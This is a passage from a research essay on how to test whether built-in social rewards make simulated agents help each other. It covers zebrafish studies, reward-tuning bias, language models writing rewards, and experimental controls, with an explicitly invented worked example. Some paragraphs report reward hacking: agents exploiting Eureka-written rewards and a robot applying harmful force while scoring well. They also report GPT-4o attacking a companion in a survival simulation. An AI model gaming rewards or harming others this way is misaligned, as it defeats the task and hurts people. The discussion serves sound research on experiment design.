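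Other researchers have applied the same reasoning to group bias. The Varsity, a student newspaper at the University of Toronto, describes work by the psychologist William Cunningham and Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind, who trained agents from two groups to play a coordination game. The agents came to interact more with their own group, although they had no built-in motive to favour it, and the bias grew when they could recognise individuals. Cunningham and Leibo treat these agents as a "null model", a baseline for how much social behaviour ordinary reinforcement learning can explain.

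### What real zebrafish inherit

McGraw and colleagues go further and suggest that social behaviour could have evolved without special mechanisms. That may be true, but zebrafish seem to have such a mechanism.

Larsch and Baier (2018), in *Biological Motion as an Innate Perceptual Mechanism Driving Social Affiliation*, showed young zebrafish black dots on a screen. The fish swam along with the dots for hours if the dots moved in short bursts, like a swimming zebrafish. The dots didn't need a fish's shape or markings. Zebrafish raised alone were tuned to the same kind of movement.

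Kappel, Förster and colleagues (2022), in *Visual recognition of social signals by a tectothalamic neural circuit*, found a cluster of neurons in the thalamus that responded most to dots moving in about 1.2 bursts per second, close to a young zebrafish's own rate of about 1.25. These neurons receive signals from the optic tectum, a visual area of the midbrain, and some connect to the hypothalamus. Larvae that had never met another fish also had these neurons. When the researchers destroyed the tectum or this part of the thalamus, the fish were less attracted to others but still kept their distance at close range.

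*Oxytocin receptors influence the development and maintenance of social behavior in zebrafish* reports that real fish raised alone developed a social preference at the usual age of two to four weeks but had lost it by eight weeks. Together, these findings suggest that zebrafish are born with an attraction to things that move like zebrafish, learn from their companions which markings to prefer, and need company to stay sociable.

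The artificial fish had no inborn attraction of this kind. Their isolation test isn't directly comparable because it offered a choice between two groups, so it couldn't show whether a fish raised alone would prefer company to an empty tank. A better comparison would be to raise artificial fish alone and then show them Larsch and Baier's dots. If they ignored the dots, or followed smoothly moving ones just as readily, curiosity would not explain the behavior of real fish.

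The zebrafish circuit could make a fish approach others directly, as the mouse's escape circuit makes it run, or it could make company rewarding and leave the fish to learn how to find it. Only the second would be an innate reward, and destroying the circuit would reduce attraction in both cases. McGraw and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Al-Imari and Gerlai that used the sight of other zebrafish as a reward in a learning task. This suggests that zebrafish can find company rewarding, but that could be a result of growing up with others.

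These experiments would be much harder to extend to human social behaviour. Swimming in a group is simpler than helping, and curiosity gives an agent no particular reason to end a companion's distress. A curious agent may even find a thrashing companion more interesting than a calm one. Scientists raised zebrafish alone to find out which social responses appear without company, but they can't do this with babies, so it would be harder to discover that a simulated child had reached the right behaviour for the wrong reason.

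## How designers' own tuning affects a test, and the controls that correct for it

Anyone who simulates a child has to choose its reward, its learner and its surroundings, and most designers keep adjusting these until the agent behaves well. They are in effect selecting across many simulated lifetimes by hand, so a hand-written reward may still succeed because of selection.

Designers very commonly tune rewards by trial and error. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning, and 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that trial and error was also used in all eight publications on self-driving cars whose authors described how they had worked.

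If every agent starts with fresh random weights, tuning can't pass habits from one agent to the next, and a success still shows that the final reward can teach that learner to help. But the designer may have been lucky. If a useless reward passes the test 5% of the time, a designer who tries 20 of them has a 64% chance of seeing at least one pass. Repeating the final test with new random seeds would expose this kind of luck, but it wouldn't detect a reward that works reliably with only one learner.

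### Rewards that fit one learner

Booth and colleagues looked for rewards of that kind in a version of Singh and colleagues' food-and-water world. Each episode lasts 200 steps, and the true score is again the number of steps without hunger. A candidate reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They trained ten agents with each of 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by the agents' true scores. They then repeated this with different learner settings.

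| Setting that changed | Rank correlation between the two sets of results |
| --- | --- |
| Discount factor γ, from 0.99 to 0.8 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor γ, from 0.99 to 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor γ, from 0.8 to 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, from 0.25 to 0.05 | 0.11 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the rewards ranked in the same order under both settings, and 0 that the two rankings were unrelated. At a correlation of 0.07, a reward that beats another under one setting has only about a 53% chance of beating it under the other. One reward gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty, and −1 otherwise. Over 1,000 further trials, agents with this reward averaged about 94,000 well-fed steps during training when γ was 0.8, but only about 13,000 when it was 0.99.

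Changing the learning algorithm had similar effects. In the most extreme case, the same reward averaged 232,055 over ten trials with one standard algorithm and 107 with another. When Booth and colleagues ran 30 more trials, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The difference was real, but picking the largest gap out of many had exaggerated it. A designer who reports the best of several tuning runs exaggerates the result in the same way.

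These results come from one small world, and the comparison of algorithms used only 107 rewards. All of those rewards had passed a basic check, and leaving out the obvious failures probably lowered the correlations. Still, a social reward that works with one learner could easily fail with another.

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people, mostly graduate students, spend an hour designing a reward and choosing a learner for the same world. Participants tried an average of 4.1 different rewards. Of the 22 who tried more than one and submitted a reward that worked in the easiest layouts, 15 (68%) had passed over a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. That percentage may overstate the problem, because a single win among several comparisons was enough to count.

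A more basic mistake, made in 53% of cases, was to submit a reward whose best policy failed at the task in some layouts. Most participants rated how good each situation was without considering how reward adds up over time. One gave the agent 0.3 for every step on which it was hungry but not thirsty, so the best policy was to stay by the water and drink forever. Similarly, if an agent earns a social reward for each step it spends comforting a distressed companion, its best policy may be to keep comforting and never end the distress.

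Tuning also affects experiments that remove a drive. Suppose a designer adjusts the food reward, the learning rate and the layout while a sympathy term is present, and then deletes the term. The remaining settings suit a reward that the agent no longer has. The agent might forage badly and have little food to share, so helping would fall for a reason unrelated to sympathy. The comparison is fairer if the designer also tunes the version without sympathy, using the same number of attempts and judging each by how well the agent forages.

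Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the real problem and once as a setting that helps the algorithm learn. Someone testing an innate reward could similarly keep the proposed drive fixed and separately list every term added to speed up learning.

### Language models that tune rewards

Language models can now do this tuning. A model writes reward code, the system trains agents with it, and the model revises the code based on the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six such methods, mostly on simulated robots. Most of its searches try eight rewards in each of five rounds, so each search trains 40 agents. In one round of Eureka, a method from 2024, the agent trained with the best of eight rewards pressed a button 89% of the time, and the agent trained with the worst never succeeded. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) tested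 Eureka on 20 tasks for robot hands. It found that 21.2% of the rewards gave no useful learning signal, and that agents exploited 10.4% of the rewards, collecting high reward while failing the task. Publishing only the winning reward leaves out how many rewards were tried and how the others failed.

Some methods, including the two that scored highest in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, also start each new agent with the weights of the best agent so far. They therefore have the same problem as Wang and colleagues' experiment, in which agents copied each other's policies.

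A search's success is also weak evidence that it found a particular reward. Each robot task came with a reference reward, which the language model never saw. The model's first rewards were already much closer to the reference than random ones, but later rounds generally didn't bring them closer. Across 40 combinations of method and task, the distance to the reference fell significantly in one and rose significantly in ten.

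The score that guides the search also affects the result. One robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch even though it once pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. A search that scored agents on how quickly a companion stopped crying could favour agents that silenced it.

*The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) counts language models' knowledge of social norms as an advantage when they write rewards. But that knowledge is a problem in a test of whether a few simple drives can produce norms, because the model may write a norm into the reward from the start. It might add a rule that rewards equal shares, for example, though people can read the code to look for such rules.

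### Agents that already know about people

Imported knowledge is much harder to find when the agent is a language model. The model has learned a great deal about human social behaviour from text before the experiment begins, so it doesn't start from scratch, even if its reward is new.

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language models in a simulated world where they could gather energy, share it, reproduce or attack each other, and gave them no goal. In one test, two agents were close to starving and there was no food. GPT-4o attacked its companion in 83.3% of trials, while Claude 3.5 Haiku shared energy in 83.3%. When the prompt presented the situation as a game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7%. These figures look like results from only six trials each, so they are imprecise. Nobody had written a drive to share or attack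 into the program, and Masumori and Ikegami attribute the behaviour to pretraining, when a model learns from large amounts of text.

The wording of a goal can also have a large effect. In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli (2026) told some groups of small language models to maximise their own energy and others to maximise the group's total. Agents with the group goal donated energy to revive companions that had run out, and sometimes shut down themselves as a result. They could do this without learning from any reward because they already understood the instruction.

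Later training can override the tendencies a model starts with. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained models on three games in which each player can gain at the other's expense. One was the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with its name removed and its moves relabelled A and B so that the models couldn't just recall the game. The models started out cooperative, but those that learned from their own payoffs became greedy. So the reward does affect how a pretrained agent behaves. Cooperation early in training, however, is no evidence about the behaviour that the reward produces.

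A pretrained model can improve during training even when its rewards are meaningless, so improvement alone does not show that the rewards are informative. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a mathematical language model with randomly assigned rewards. Its accuracy on a standard test rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when they rewarded correct answers.

Researchers disagree about why. Shao and colleagues argue that a detail of the training algorithm amplifies whatever the model already tends to do. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) suggests that the model had already seen the test problems, since only correct rewards produced steady gains on newly generated ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) notes that the original gains did not carry over to some other model families, and treats the question as open.

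Previous exposure to the problems can't be the whole explanation. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains from random rewards on synthetic arithmetic problems too. They took two versions of one model, one saved slightly later in training than the other, and trained both on the same set of answers with the same random rewards. When the later version had written the answers, it gained 13.7 percentage points on average and the earlier version gained 2.9. The difference must come from the starting weights, because everything else was identical.

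If a language model becomes more helpful while training on a sympathy reward, random rewards might have had the same effect, so the experimenter needs to train another copy of the model on random rewards and compare the two. Even then, the experiment would show what the sympathy reward adds to a model that already knows how people treat each other, not whether a newborn could learn to help from it.

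### Controls and what they rule out

| Control | Explanation it helps to rule out |
| --- | --- |
| Freeze the reward before the final test | The agents needed a reward that kept changing |
| Give the frozen reward to fresh learners | Inherited weights or an inherited learning rule did most of the work |
| Test behaviour at birth, with learning off | The agents never had to learn to help |
| Remove the drive from birth | The agents would have learned to help without it |
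| Remove the drive after learning | The adults help only while the drive is active |
| Shuffle the social signal | Any extra reward would have had the same effect |
| Reverse the social signal | The agents help whatever their reward favours |
| Run a tuned baseline with no social drive | Food, curiosity or the rules of the world were enough |
| Change the learner and the world | The reward suits only one setup |
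| Report every tuning run | The published result was a lucky one among many |

The most direct check on a reward tuned by people or an outer loop is to freeze it and give it to a new learner. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, did this with rewards that a program had inferred by comparing pairs of short clips of behaviour. The agent that trained alongside the changing reward often did well, but a new agent with random weights sometimes failed when trained on the finished version.

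In a simulated running task, training the original agent for longer improved its own running but made the new agents perform worse. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the clips came to show mostly skilled running, so the reward gave poor guidance to beginners. An evolved social reward could have the same fault if it develops among agents that already feed each other well, because it may then give a clumsy newborn little guidance on what to do first.

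Designers can reduce this problem by resetting the learner during the search, so that the reward has to keep working for beginners. *EvIL* (2024) combined such resets with averaging over several reward models, and new agents then learned much better from the final reward. It also evolved an extra reward term that sped up their learning further. But that term required its own search over 300 generations, which a test of an innate drive would have to count as part of the tuning.

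A test at birth reveals inherited habits but not an inherited advantage in learning, like the one in Midler and Vazquez's networks, so the fresh learner needs a standard learning rule as well as random weights.

If agents that lack a drive from birth never help, but adults keep helping after losing it, then agents need the drive to learn to help but not to continue. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's agent with an internal model behaved this way after its caregiver left. If agents that lack the drive from birth help just as much as those with it, they don't need it to learn. Designers should also test adults that lose the drive twice, once with learning off and once with it on, to see whether the habit fades.

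An incorrect signal stopped Sanyal's planner from helping, but Yoshida and Man's learners could still help with untrained decoders. Shuffling the signal therefore takes more care with a learner. One option is to play back the distress recorded in a different agent's life, so that the learner gets a similar amount of social reward at similar intervals but nothing it does for its own companion affects that reward. A more drastic option is to reverse the signal. A fresh learner should then come to avoid helping, and if an evolved agent keeps helping throughout its life, its behaviour probably doesn't depend on the drive. Reversal can also reveal shielding, because an agent with a faulty drive may help *more* once the sign flips.

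A baseline must also exclude incentives in the rules of the world. For example, a selfish agent might feed its partner because the partner's death ends the episode and cuts off the agent's own food. Sanyal avoided this by letting the agent's episode continue after the partner died. The baseline should include curiosity too, since McGraw, Lee and Wood's fish formed groups with no social drive.

The final test should use learners and worlds that the designer didn't use for tuning. It helps to include learners of different abilities. The robot comparison used a modest algorithm because a stronger one solved several tasks under almost any reasonable reward, which hid the differences between rewards. A very capable learner might also discover that helping leads to returned favours, and then the social drive would seem to add nothing.

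Complete reporting is probably the easiest control, but researchers often neglect it. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* closely examined ten papers on self-driving and found that only one fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode. For a social drive, the report should also state what the designers looked at while tuning. If they adjusted the agent only until it foraged well, and never measured helping, they had little opportunity to select for helping.

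### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose researchers evolve agents that have a social drive and then cross two of these controls. Some agents get the evolved starting weights and others get random ones. Within each group, half have the drive from birth and half never have it. The rates below are invented and show the share of adults that help a hungry companion.

| Starting weights | Drive on | Drive off | Effect of the drive |
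| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inherited | 0.80 | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| Fresh | 0.25 | 0.05 | +0.20 |
| Effect of inheritance | +0.55 | +0.65 | |

The drive adds 0.20 in a fresh learner and 0.10 in an evolved one, while inheritance alone adds 0.65. So most of the helping in the evolved population doesn't depend on having the drive now, though the drive may have helped their ancestors learn the behaviour.

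Researchers who ran only part of this experiment could reach very different conclusions. If they only compared the evolved agents with fresh agents that had no drive, they might credit the drive with the whole difference of 0.75. If they only deleted the drive from evolved agents, they would see a fall of 0.10 and might conclude that the drive hardly matters, even though it makes helping five times as common in fresh learners.

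The 0.75 has no single correct division between the drive and inheritance, because the split depends on which is added first. The drive gets 0.20 and inheritance 0.55 if the drive is added first, but 0.10 and 0.65 if inheritance is added first. A ceiling effect could partly explain why the drive has a smaller effect in evolved agents, since 70% of them already help without it. It doesn't seem to explain all of the difference, because the drive multiplies the odds of helping by 6.3 in fresh agents and by only 1.7 in evolved ones.

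With 100 agents in each of the four groups, the drive's effect in fresh learners is 0.20 ± 0.10, at 95% confidence. The difference between its two effects is 0.10 ± 0.15, which is compatible with no difference. Reducing the uncertainty in that difference to below 0.10 takes more than 230 agents per group. The researchers also need to repeat the evolution itself, because even a thousand agents descended from one population are evidence about only one evolutionary run.

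Evolved agents may have inherited a learning rule as well as weights. A third row, with fresh weights and the evolved learning rule, would separate their effects.

### When an agent fails to learn from scratch

A helping rate of 0.25 in fresh learners is modest, and a real experiment might well find zero. A rate of zero wouldn't refute the reward specification, because the learner may be too weak, the world too poor or its lifetime too short. Aintelope's agents, for example, showed almost nothing about cooperation because they hadn't learned to feed themselves.

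An ordinary learner may also lack mechanisms that the proposal requires. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes gives the example of someone who sees a big spider and closes their eyes. If the innate reward responded only to spiders in view, closing the eyes would bring relief, and the person would learn that an unseen spider is fine. On his account, the brain has learned predictors that also respond to the *thought* of a spider, so the unpleasant feeling continues. A similar predictor for other people updates only when someone is present, which keeps people from gradually ceasing to care about absent friends. A standard learner penalized for seeing distress has neither feature, so Byrnes's proposal could still be right even if that learner learns to look away.

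Designers can check for some of these problems before blaming the specification. In a small world, they can calculate the best policy under the reward. If that policy doesn't involve helping, the problem is the combination of reward and world, and a better learner probably won't help either. If it does involve helping, they can give the same learner a direct bonus each time it feeds its companion. If the learner still doesn't learn to help, it can't provide a fair test of a subtler drive.

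If the learner fails that check, an outer loop can improve it without selecting for helping. The loop changes only a few settings, such as the learning rate, memory size and amount of exploration, and every newborn gets fresh random weights. It scores the agents on tasks with no companions, such as finding food, avoiding hazards and carrying objects. The designers then freeze the settings and introduce companions and the social drive for the first time.

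Booth and colleagues' results suggest using several different non-social rewards in the tasks, since settings that suit one may not suit another. At least one task should also involve delays as long as those in the social world. If every task gives its reward within ten steps, the search may settle on a discount factor of around 0.9, at which a favour returned 100 steps later counts for less than 0.003% of its value.

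A failed test is much stronger evidence against a specification when the learner is competent. Suppose researchers think a specification has a 50% chance of being right. With a poor learner, a correct specification might produce helping in 30% of tests and an incorrect one in 5%. A single failure then lowers their estimate to 42%. If a better learner raises the rate for a correct specification to 90%, the same failure lowers the estimate to about 10%.
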